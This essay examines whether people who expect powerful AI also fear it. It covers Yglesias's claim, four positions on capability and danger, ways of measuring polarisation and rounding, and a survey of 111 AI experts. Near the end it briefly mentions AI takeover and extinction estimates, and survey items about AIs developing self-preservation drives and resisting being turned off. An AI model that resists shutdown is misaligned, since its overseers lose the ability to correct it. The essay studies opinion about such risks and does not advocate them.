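# How beliefs about AI capability and AI danger are distributed among researchers and the public

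## Two claims about who fears AI and who does not

People disagree about how powerful artificial intelligence will become and how dangerous it will be. On the first question, some expect machines to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as humans, while others expect them to remain useful but limited tools. An answer to one question does not settle the other. A Slate Star Codex post about what AI researchers believe noted that someone can expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it far in the future and still want preparations to begin now.

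People disagree about whether the two answers go together in practice, and the question now has some political weight. In September 2026, a junior employee of the AI company Anthropic drew 142 million views on X with a warning that AI could end humanity. Members of Congress responded with calls for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar warnings for years. To predict who will resist such calls, we need to know why some people aren't worried. They may think that powerful AI will turn out well, or that nobody is about to build it.

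One view is that nearly everyone who expects AI to be powerful also expects it to be dangerous, so people divide into those who expect both and those who expect neither. The rival view is that these camps come largely from the labels debaters use, and that many people hold views in between, or expect powerful AI but only moderate danger.

### The vocabulary

*Powerful AI* here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *Superintelligence* means AI that far surpasses the best human minds in every field. Some writers include more in the definition. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport defines it as systems so much smarter than humans that we cannot hope to contain or control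 them. Anyone who expects superintelligence in that sense also expects danger, simply because of how the word is defined.

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system's goals match those of people. In the Vice interview *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark divided this task into getting a machine to understand our goals, adopt them, and keep them as it gets smarter. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car does exactly what the passenger asked, and the passenger arrives covered in vomit with helicopters in pursuit.

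*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that a person gives to an AI catastrophe, usually human extinction or something close to it. People commonly use it to mean the *overall risk*, which takes into account the chance that powerful AI never arrives. The *conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe if powerful AI does arrive. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, someone who gives powerful AI a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 50 percent chance if it does, puts the overall risk at 10 percent. Someone who is certain that powerful AI is coming and puts the conditional risk at 10 percent has the same p(doom), though the two disagree about both how likely powerful AI is and how dangerous it would be.

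### Four positions

Crossing the two questions gives four positions, and each has well-known holders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks AI will be *powerful and dangerous*. He does not expect machines to hate people, just as builders who put a skyscraper on top of an ant heap, in the comparison Newport reports, have nothing against the ants.

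Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who started the effective accelerationism movement, expects AI to be *powerful and safe*, or at least powerful and welcome. According to *The Future of AI* in The Wesleyan Argus, he believes that AGI will speed up technological progress and that people who want to slow AI research are contributing to the decline of civilisation.

Newport himself is among those who consider AI *limited and dangerous*. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames AI's harms on laboratories' reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence, which he believes they will not achieve. He would be happy with an industry that made useful products and followed common-sense safety rules. He wants outside intervention because he thinks the laboratories' ideology keeps them from reforming themselves.

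The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to *limited and safe*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists the claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that it disputes. In the critics' wording, these include that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that control is enough to mitigate the risk even without alignment. "Safe" here means that Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control, not that they think it is harmless.

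"Dangerous" is the more ambiguous of the two words. Yudkowsky means extinction, Newport means the side effects of careless laboratories, and others who think AI is limited mean biased decisions, disinformation or lost jobs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel that followed as revealing a budding conflict of identities between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and people most concerned about the future risks of powerful AI. Both sides fear AI, so a poll that asked only whether AI is dangerous would get a "yes" from both and would not show their disagreement.

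### The claim that optimists are doubters

The first claim is that most AI "optimists" are really "superintelligence skeptics". Matthew Yglesias, a political columnist, made it in August 2024 in *What the AI debate is really about* (Yglesias, 2024), where he objected to pitting "doomers" against "optimists". (Opponents of the so-called doomers coined the word "doomer", and many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, according to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.) He thinks neither word fits. Few of the people who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed; they say that a powerful technology can do terrible harm if its makers proceed heedlessly. Most people on the other side do not expect powerful AI, so they are not optimists about it. Some are hard sceptics who see a bubble, and others are soft sceptics who like AI the way they liked the last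 product cycle. Yglesias calls the whole group "normalizers" because they have the same arguments about AI that they had about crypto, the metaverse and social media.

The economist Brad DeLong, for example, grants in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* (2026) that AI will have more impact than bitcoin, but he gets the same "vibe" from both because he sees no evidence that either is about to rapidly and totally overturn human society.

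The claim has two halves, and either can be true without the other. The first is that people who expect AI to be safe doubt that it will be powerful, and the second is that people who expect AI to be powerful fear it. Both require the view that AI will be powerful and safe to be rare, the first among people who expect safety and the second among people who expect power. Suppose that, of 100 people, 80 think AI will be limited and safe, 10 powerful and safe, and 10 powerful and dangerous. Of the 90 who expect safety, 80 doubt AI's power, so the first half holds. Of the 20 who expect power, only 10 are afraid, so the second half fails. If instead 80 think AI will be powerful and dangerous, 10 powerful and safe, and 10 limited and safe, the second half holds and the first fails.

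Yglesias states the first half outright. The second rests on an aside about "a handful of true accelerationists" who sincerely want silicon-based minds to supplant humanity. They expect the same outcome as Yudkowsky but welcome it, so they do not expect AI to be safe in the ordinary sense. Yglesias hardly mentions people who think that powerful AI is coming and that humans will benefit from it.

Tegmark had already separated these ways of being unworried in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Life Club's *Life 3.0 Summary and Review*, digital utopians welcome artificial life as the natural next step in evolution, while techno-sceptics expect it to have no impact any time soon. A third group, the beneficial-AI movement, does not take the benefits for granted. After some months of reading and conversation, Yglesias guesses that there are a great many techno-sceptics and very few utopians.

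Yglesias returned to the subject in September 2026, when the economist Tyler Cowen was challenging people worried about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he has had from "safetyists" is mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia." The anecdote fits his picture, but it bears on a different claim, that people who fear AI expect it to be powerful. It doesn't show that people who expect AI to be powerful fear it, since someone can buy Nvidia shares without fearing AI.

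Neither half rules out people who think AI is limited and dangerous. Yglesias does not try to rule them out, since his normalizers include people who are deeply worried about algorithmic bias and racism. The starker picture, in which people find AI either both powerful and dangerous or neither, needs a further argument that those people are few or that their worries belong to a different subject.

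### Three sides and a diagram

A year before Yglesias's essay, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had divided the debate differently. Long (2023), in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, argued that newcomers find the debate baffling because it has three sides. Doomers, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, fear the end of the world. Boosters, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, fear that panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving the world. Realists, such as the researchers Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, worry about what powerful people will do with AI to everyone else. On almost any question, two of the sides agree against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, realists and boosters that extinction is not a pressing worry, and boosters and doomers that AGI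 may be only a few years away.

Long's example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that it does. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against them, but Long at first could not reconcile their two arguments. LeCun treated the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve, while Mitchell questioned whether AI could reach a stage in the near term where it might threaten humanity. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), published a month after Long's post, also described three sides, but less sympathetically than Long did.

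Long's scheme leaves out people who think AI is limited and safe. A commenter on Long's post drew a two-by-two diagram that included them. Long asked who thinks that AI is neither moving fast towards AGI nor very risky. The commenter replied that the economist Robin Hanson arguably does, and added that people who find AI unimportant mostly stay out of the debate.

Judging by the labels in that exchange, the diagram appears to have fast progress on the right and low risk at the top, so its upper right corner means "powerful and safe". On a chart where danger increases up the page, the same corner means "powerful and dangerous", so "the upper right quadrant" is useless without the axes. The *AI Perspective Matrix*, from the blog of the image-processing company imgix, crosses the same two questions but uses its own names for the quadrants.

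| Position | A holder | Name in the three-sided scheme | Name in the company matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | Yudkowsky | Doomers | Alarmists |
| Powerful and safe | Verdon | Boosters | Evangelists |
| Limited and dangerous | Newport | Realists | Critics |
| Limited and safe | Narayanan and Kapoor | (none) | Skeptics |

The three-sided scheme and Yglesias's claim conflict over LeCun. Long lists him as a booster, and boosters are supposed to expect AGI soon. But a commenter pointed out that LeCun has called large language models an off-ramp on the path to AI and has said that nobody has yet built a machine as smart as a cat. If he thinks AGI is that far off, he belongs with the people who think AI is limited and safe, at least for now, which is where Yglesias would put a prominent optimist. Another commenter suspected that only doomers really believe AGI is near. This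 evidence is limited to one case and one suspicion, though LeCun is a prominent figure.

### People in between

One commenter in the same discussion raised an objection that applies to all such classifications, doubting that views cluster so neatly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the commenter pointed out, fit none of the three sides, because they voice concern about existential risk but are keen to build AI. The commenter summed up their view as "AI is risky, but if we get it right it will save us all". The four positions do not fit them much better, since they warn that AI is powerful and dangerous while betting, through their companies, that it will be powerful and safe. According to the commenter, their real disagreement with Yudkowsky is over how hard the danger is to prevent. Tegmark is also hard to place. Long lists him as a doomer,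 yet he told Vice that he was optimistic about an inspiring future with AI, provided that people did the necessary work.

Other readers said they belonged to several camps at once. One, who works on climate change, identified as a little bit doomer and a little bit accelerationist. Long partly conceded the point. A friend had asked him which of his own categories he fit into, and he found that the answer depended on the day.

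In *AI Views Snapshots*, Bensinger (2023) wrote that arguments on Twitter focus on which tribe a person belongs to, and that they would go better with concrete claims and probabilities. He drew a chart for people to fill in. It separates questions that tribal labels combine: whether AI better at science than the best human scientists will exist by 2035, whether such AI would be able to disempower humanity within ten years, whether it would do so, and whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time. Someone can put 90 percent on the second of these and 20 percent on the third, a combination that no tribal label describes. Ango, in *AI speculation*, prefers five axes, including how suddenly AI would improve and whether control of it should be centralised.

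Some public figures do give middling numbers. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, a collection of quotations on the site AI Opinions, includes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in April 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20 percent, and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said about 15 percent that November. Khan's figure deserves less weight, since she introduced it by saying that she had to stay an optimist and would hedge towards lower risk. The site files Christiano's answer under "little chance" and Khan's under "unlikely", although the numbers are nearly the same.

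The rival claim also covers people who do nothing about the risk. Some writers on AI risk think that machine-learning researchers who ignore it are less often confident that AI will go well, or that powerful AI is far off, than they appear. On their account, the usual researcher has not thought about it much, or sees reasons for both worry and calm, ends up moderately concerned, and carries on because nothing has yet forced a change. If so, a good part of the field holds neither of the beliefs that Yglesias's claim links. A sceptic can answer that these researchers may have no probability in mind at all, because they leave extinction out of the outcomes they consider and only think of a figure when somebody asks for one on a questionnaire.

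There are also intermediate views on how powerful AI will become, and they matter more to Yglesias's claim than the intermediate views on danger. In April 2023, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sorted possible futures in *Five Worlds of AI* by how far AI advances and whether it turns out well. In AI-Fizzle, the technology stalls. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI remains a tool in human hands but changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for the better in Futurama and for the worse in AI-Dystopia. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI becomes something like a new species, which treats us as a benevolent god would in Singularia and wipes us out in Paperclipalypse.

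A person who expects Futurama can count for or against Yglesias's claim, depending on what qualifies as powerful AI. AI in that world performs many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost. Most people would call that powerful, but it is not superintelligence. Yglesias sets the bar at superintelligence, and by that standard this person is an optimist who doubts AI's power, which supports his claim. If the bar is an economic revolution, the same person expects powerful AI with moderate danger, which counts against it.

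Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) pools predictions from 245 people on the forecasting site. It gives 29.9 percent to Futurama, 26.3 percent to AI-Dystopia and 18.3 percent to Singularia, so the two middle worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, together get more than half. The pooled figures don't show whether individual forecasters spread their predictions across several worlds or whether different forecasters were certain of different worlds.

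Yglesias himself has ended up undecided about how far AI will go. In February 2026 he wrote that AI progress was giving him writer's block, because it is hard to write good articles with "no idea if everything is about to change". This provoked DeLong, who did not see two diverging futures to choose between. He compared Yglesias to Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two equal piles of hay.

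## What the data would have to show

Examples such as Newport and Verdon show that some people hold each of the four positions, and surveys can measure how many do. But a survey can also seem to confirm Yglesias's claim for reasons unrelated to how people think about AI. Small made-up populations make those reasons easy to see.

### Doubters among optimists, optimists among believers

The two halves of Yglesias's claim are about different groups, so each needs its own percentage. Take an invented population of 1,000:

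| | Expect safety | Expect danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt powerful AI | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Expect powerful AI | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 people who expect safety, 570 (79 percent) doubt that powerful AI is coming, so the claim that optimists are doubters holds here. A columnist who interviewed only optimists would mostly meet doubters, and would be right to report that. The claim that believers are afraid is weak, because 150 of the 400 people who believe powerful AI is coming (37.5 percent) expect safety.

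The 79 percent means little until it is compared with the share of doubters in the whole population, which is 60 percent. If the two opinions were unrelated, doubters would also make up 60 percent of the optimists, and "most optimists are doubters" would be true only because most people are doubters. Here the two opinions are linked, since doubters make up 79 percent of those who expect safety and only 11 percent of those who expect danger.

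The 79 percent also depends on whom the pollster asks. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 respondents are doubters, and that doubters and believers each divide over safety in the same proportions as before. Then 190 doubters and 300 believers expect safety, and doubters fall to 39 percent of the optimists because the sample contains more believers. So Yglesias's claim could be true of a politics newsletter's readers and false of people at an AI conference. The share of believers who expect safety is 37.5 percent in both samples, which makes it a better figure for comparing surveys.

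### Why p(doom) cannot test the claim

Many people state their fear of AI as a p(doom), or overall risk, and it is tempting to check whether people who expect powerful AI give higher numbers. They nearly always will, because the chance of powerful AI is one of the ingredients of the number. Write C for that chance, D for the conditional risk, and B for the risk of an AI catastrophe if powerful AI never arrives. The overall risk is then

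R = C·D + (1 − C)·B

Someone who thinks that only powerful AI could wipe out humanity might set B to zero. In an invented group where everyone does this, equal numbers of people put C at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At each of these levels, half put D at 0.1 and half at 0.5, so knowing how likely a person thinks powerful AI is doesn't help predict how dangerous they think it would be.

| Chance of powerful AI (C) | Overall risk if D = 0.1 | Overall risk if D = 0.5 | Average overall risk |
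|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The average overall risk rises ninefold from the top row to the bottom. The covariance of C and R is the average of D (0.3) times the variance of C (0.107), or 0.032. Dividing that by the two standard deviations, 0.327 and 0.154, gives a correlation of about 0.63. Most social scientists would call that strong, but it comes entirely from multiplying C by D to get R. Only the conditional risk, D, can show whether people who believe more in AI's capability also see that capability as more dangerous.

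B, the chance of catastrophe if AI stays limited, matters when "catastrophe" means something broader than extinction. A hypothetical respondent might put the chance of powerful AI (C) at 0.1, the chance of catastrophe if AI becomes powerful (D) at 0.5, and B at 0.1. The overall risk is then 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14, and most of it comes from AI that never becomes powerful. This person doubts that AI will become powerful but still has a fairly high p(doom). If someone thinks limited AI is just as likely to cause a catastrophe as powerful AI, B equals D, and their beliefs about capability don't affect the overall risk.

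When B is zero, dividing R by C recovers an individual's conditional risk, but the same method doesn't work for group medians. Suppose three people put C at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and D at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their overall risks are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.09. The median overall risk (0.09) divided by the median chance of powerful AI (0.5) is 0.18, but the median conditional risk is 0.5. Even for individuals, rounding can distort the result when C is small. Someone who puts C at 1 percent and rounds an overall risk of 0.3 percent up to 1 percent appears to think that powerful AI would certainly be catastrophic, when their actual estimate of that risk is 30 percent.

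It is better to ask for the conditional risk directly, as some surveys of machine-learning researchers do. But doubters then have to imagine a machine they may consider impossible, and their answers may depend on which machine comes to mind. A correlation between C and D would also still need explaining. People who expect powerful AI within five years might fear it more because there would be so little time to prepare, or they might expect technology in general to have dramatic effects.

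### Quadrants without camps

A two-by-two table needs a dividing line on each question, and researchers often put it at the median, which can make many people with moderate views look like two opposing groups.

Suppose that opinions on AI's power and on its danger each follow a bell curve, and that the two correlate at 0.5. Cut both at their medians and count the people who land on the same side on both questions, high on both or low on both. For two normally distributed opinions with correlation ρ, that share is

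1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The arcsine of 0.5 is π/6, so the share of people in the "powerful and dangerous" and "limited and safe" boxes combined is 1/2 + 1/6, or two thirds. In an invented population of 1,200, that puts 400 people in each of those boxes and 200 in each of the other two. A three-dimensional plot of these opinions would show a single hill, stretched along the diagonal and highest where the dividing lines cross, because more people hold views near the middle of both scales than near any other point. The table makes the same population look split in two because it has no box for the middle. Someone slightly above both medians is counted as "powerful and dangerous", in the same box as Yudkowsky.

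Even with no correlation between the two beliefs, half of people think AI is either powerful and dangerous or neither. A correlation of 0.2 raises that share to 56 percent, and one of 0.8 raises it to 80 percent. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to produce a dramatic-sounding figure like two thirds.

Splitting respondents at the median also puts half of them on each side, whatever they believe. If everyone in a survey put the conditional risk between 4 and 6 percent, half of them would still be on the "dangerous" side. A fixed threshold avoids this, and two are better because they create a middle group. For example, researchers could group estimates of conditional risk into below 5 percent, 5 to 30 percent, and above 30 percent. These thresholds are debatable, but readers can see them and try others.

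### What "polarised" can mean

Showing that there are two opposed camps would take more than a correlation. Opinion would have to be polarised in the sense of having two separate peaks with few people between them. Social scientists use "polarised" more loosely. *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) found surprisingly little guidance in the literature on how to define the term and proposed four principles of its own.

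Dispersion is how far apart opinions are, measured by the variance. For AI, it would mean estimates of conditional risk that run from near zero to near certainty. Bimodality is the extent to which people cluster into separate camps with few between them, so answers about AI would concentrate around two separate values. Constraint means that a person's opinion on one issue predicts his or her opinion on another. Yglesias's claim is about this kind of link, between capability beliefs and conditional risk. Consolidation means that opinions line up with social groups, such as political parties. On AI, it might put software engineers on one side and philosophers on the other.

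DiMaggio and colleagues showed why extreme opinions are not enough to create camps by imagining a world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses which extreme by flipping a coin. Each issue would divide people as sharply as possible, yet no lasting camps could form, because allies on one issue would be opponents on the next. In the AI version, half of the population is sure that powerful AI is coming, half is sure that it isn't, and each person's view on whether to expect danger is set by a coin flip. A quarter of the population holds each of the four combinations of views. Opinion on both questions is as polarised as it can be, and both halves of Yglesias's claim are false. The single hill is the opposite case, with a correlation but no camps. Two opposed camps would require two peaks on each question and a correlation between the questions.

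The distinction matters because studies of "polarisation" may measure different things. DiMaggio and colleagues examined two long-running American surveys and found little sign of growing polarisation over two decades, except on abortion and between Republicans and Democrats. Evans, in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, added more recent data and again found little evidence of general polarisation. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, instead define polarisation as rising correlations between attitudes on different issues. These correlations can rise even if the spread of opinion on each issue stays the same.

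Different kinds of polarisation need not occur together. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) put 1.14 million survey respondents on common political scales and ranked countries by spread, bimodality and alignment (how well people's positions on different dimensions line up). The rank correlation was −0.15 between spread and bimodality, −0.08 between bimodality and alignment, and +0.28 between spread and alignment. A country that ranks high on one measure is therefore at most slightly more likely to rank high on another, and for two of the three pairs it is slightly less likely.

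Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the correlation between a person's social and economic views is 0.70 in the United States, while the median across 83 countries is −0.015. Within the United States, it rises from 0.15 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.54 among the most interested third. These correlations are between political opinions, so the figures don't apply to opinions about AI. But they are a good reason not to assume that two beliefs linked among people who argue about AI for a living are also linked among everyone else.

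### Measuring the middle

On a five-point scale, where 1 means "no danger" and 5 means "extreme danger", the standard deviation is 2 when half of the people answer 1 and half answer 5, the widest split possible. It is 1.41 when answers are spread evenly over all five points. One might hope to read off the degree of polarisation from where a survey falls between such values, but the standard deviation doesn't show the shape. Each row of this table describes 100 invented people:

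| People answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Standard deviation | Bimodality coefficient | Largest rise away from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10, 10, 60, 10, 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0 |

A population in two clean camps at 2 and 4 has the same standard deviation as one where 60 percent of people are exactly in the middle, and a smaller standard deviation than a population with no camps at all. Most real surveys fall between consensus and total division, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, observes that this is where the choice between measuring spread and measuring bimodality matters, because the two agree at the extremes.

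Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, raise a related objection to the variance. They think polarisation should increase when people on the same side of an issue move closer to each other, but this can lower the variance. If four equal groups put the risk of catastrophe at 0, 20, 80 and 100 percent, the standard deviation is 41 points. If the lower two groups then agree on 10 percent and the upper two on 90, each camp is more unified, but the standard deviation falls to 40. Lee and Sobel propose instead measuring how far a distribution is from one with everybody at the two ends of the scale.

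The bimodality coefficient in the table tries to capture shape with one formula:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of people's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and depends heavily on how many people are in the tails. DiMaggio and colleagues subtract 3 from kurtosis so that a bell curve scores zero, but the formula here uses the figure before subtraction. A bell curve has no skewness and a kurtosis of 3, so its coefficient is 1/3. A flat distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8, so its coefficient is 1/1.8, or 5/9 (about 0.56). Researchers read anything above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks.

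Lopsidedness alone can raise the score. An exponential distribution is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, so it has only one peak. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9, so it scores (4 + 1)/9, or 5/9. The distribution in the last row of the table falls just as steadily and scores 0.76. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) gives a lopsided one-peaked set of 100 values that scores higher than a similar set with two peaks. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure with 10,000 simulated values whose frequency declines steadily from one end of the scale. This is a serious defect for studying AI risk, because a survey in which most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones would have this shape.

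The coefficient also doesn't measure the relative size of the camps. Any distribution with only two values scores 1, the maximum, even if 95 people answer 1 percent and 5 answer 50 percent. On a five-point scale, the threshold is too low, because evenly spread answers exceed it with a score of 0.59.

Pfister and colleagues recommend checking the coefficient against Hartigan's dip test. The test finds the one-peaked distribution that best fits the answers and measures the largest gap between its cumulative curve and that of the answers. It then checks how often random samples from a flat distribution would produce a gap that large. The last column of the table uses a simpler method that Di Martino and colleagues also review, the distance from unimodality. This method starts at the tallest bar of a histogram, moves outwards in both directions, and records the largest increase from one bar to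 the next. If the bars never rise, the distance is zero. The method gets all five rows right, though it cannot tell camps at 1 and 5 from camps at 2 and 4. *SimPol* (2026), which lists nine senses of polarisation in a single opinion, treats the measures as complements rather than substitutes. That seems right, and for a survey question with five possible answers, printing all five percentages is better still.

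### Problems in the answers themselves

None of these measures can correct for poor survey answers, and verbal scales are one source of error. Scoring answers from 1 to 5 assumes that "slight" and "moderate" danger are as far apart as "severe" and "extreme" danger, but respondents only told the pollster which is worse. In *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization*, Mouw and Sobel (2001) criticised the 1996 study's finding on abortion, the main exception to its general result, on these grounds. Using a model based only on the order of the answers, they found little support for growing polarisation on abortion in one of the two surveys. That survey had also changed its wording partway through. In 1980 it used both versions, and 27.5 percent chose the most permissive answer in the old wording, compared with 36.8 percent in the new.

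Combining surveys that ask different questions can make opinion look divided when it isn't. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared raw figures, Iceland appeared to have the most divided public in the world, because respondents to its national election study were 0.78 standard deviations away from Icelanders in another survey. Short questionnaires also inflate spread, since a few noisy answers scatter people more widely than their real opinions do. Correcting for both problems cut the average country's spread from 0.72 to 0.52. A study of AI opinion that pools a survey of researchers with a poll of the public could find two peaks that come from differences between the questionnaires.

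"Don't know" answers also need care. DiMaggio and colleagues left them out, reasoning that ignorance does not make a person moderate, but acknowledged that this could exaggerate polarisation if they were wrong. Suppose 350 people out of 1,000 say AI is powerful and dangerous, 350 say it is limited and safe, 100 take one of the other two positions, and 200 don't know. The two main camps contain 70 percent of everyone, but 87.5 percent of those who chose a position. People who never return the questionnaire raise a similar problem, made harder because nobody knows what they would have said.

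### Round numbers and stretched axes

Asking for probabilities avoids the vagueness of words, but people round their answers. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes that people who estimate probabilities tend to answer in multiples of 5 or 10 percent. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018) finds the same pattern in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. A later version of that paper (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) reports that about half of the respondents answer more finely near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle of the scale. For those people, 2 percent is probably a considered answer, while 50 percent may mean anything from 40 to 60.

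Rounding can also create a peak. Suppose 1,000 hypothetical people have estimates of the conditional risk that follow an exponential curve with an average of 15 percent, so low estimates are the most common and there is no second camp. Each person reports whichever of 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent is closest. About 180 people answer 1, 210 answer 5, 470 answer 10 and 135 answer 50. A chart of the answers shows a tall bar at 10, nothing between 10 and 50, and a bar at 50 that looks like a camp of pessimists. Fewer than 4 percent of these people actually put the risk at 50 percent or higher, but 13.5 percent appear to. Rounding also lowers the average from 15 percent to just under 13.

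People round their answers on other subjects too. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, a study in which people scored their own health, 89 percent of the scores ended in 0 and another 9 percent in 5. Most scores were high, with a peak between 71 and 80, but an unusual number fell between 41 and 50, as would be expected if many people settled on 50. According to *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026), smokers report their cigarette counts in multiples of 5, 10 or 20, which can distort estimates of average consumption. Giustinelli and colleagues address rounding by inferring from each person's other answers how coarsely he or she rounds, then replacing the reported number with a range. A survey that asks each person for only one or two probabilities provides little basis for this inference. Its analysts can at least use histogram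 bars wide enough to group 50 with nearby values, and they should distrust a dip test on the raw answers, since heaps at round numbers can look like real peaks.

The choice of axis also changes how the distribution looks. A linear axis gives every percentage point the same width, while a logarithmic axis gives the same width to every multiplication by the same number. The gap between 10 and 50 percent is ten times as wide as the gap between 1 and 5 on a linear axis, but the two are equal on a logarithmic axis because each is a factor of five. The bar at 50 then looks no more isolated than the one at 1. The peak can also move. The exponential curve in the last example peaks at zero on a linear axis, but at 15 percent if the same estimates are drawn as a smooth curve on a logarithmic axis.

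A logarithmic axis can also reveal camps that a linear one hides. Suppose half of a group gives answers around 0.1 percent and the other half around 10 percent, a hundredfold difference. On a linear chart with bars ten points wide, nearly everyone falls into the first two bars, and the group seems to agree that the risk is low. A logarithmic chart shows two separate peaks. Both charts are accurate, but the hundredfold difference matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and not when asking whether anybody expects one. People who answer exactly zero are a problem for claims about those who think AI is safe, because a logarithmic axis has no place for zero. Whoever draws the chart must either drop these people or give them all the same small number, which creates a new peak at the bottom of the scale.

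## Whether researchers who see little danger also doubt powerful AI

Testing Yglesias's claim on researchers means asking the same people how capable AI will become and how dangerous it will be. Few surveys have done that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest. It surveyed 111 AI experts on both subjects and tried to find out why some aren't worried.

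### Field's 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people who had either worked in machine learning for at least a year after their degree or published at least one peer-reviewed paper. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the list also included about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. About 10 percent of those invited replied, and Field warns that people already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply than sceptics.

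The questionnaire defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. This definition is demanding, and almost anyone would call such a system powerful.

Field based the statements in the questionnaire on other researchers' objections. In 2022, Vael Gates had interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the top nine as statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

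| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean | Overall mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 | 1.31 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.34 | 1.17 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.54 | 1.18 |
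| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.06 | 1.07 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 | 1.19 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 1.32 |
| 7. Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 1.03 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.17 | 1.18 |
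| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 | 1.13 |

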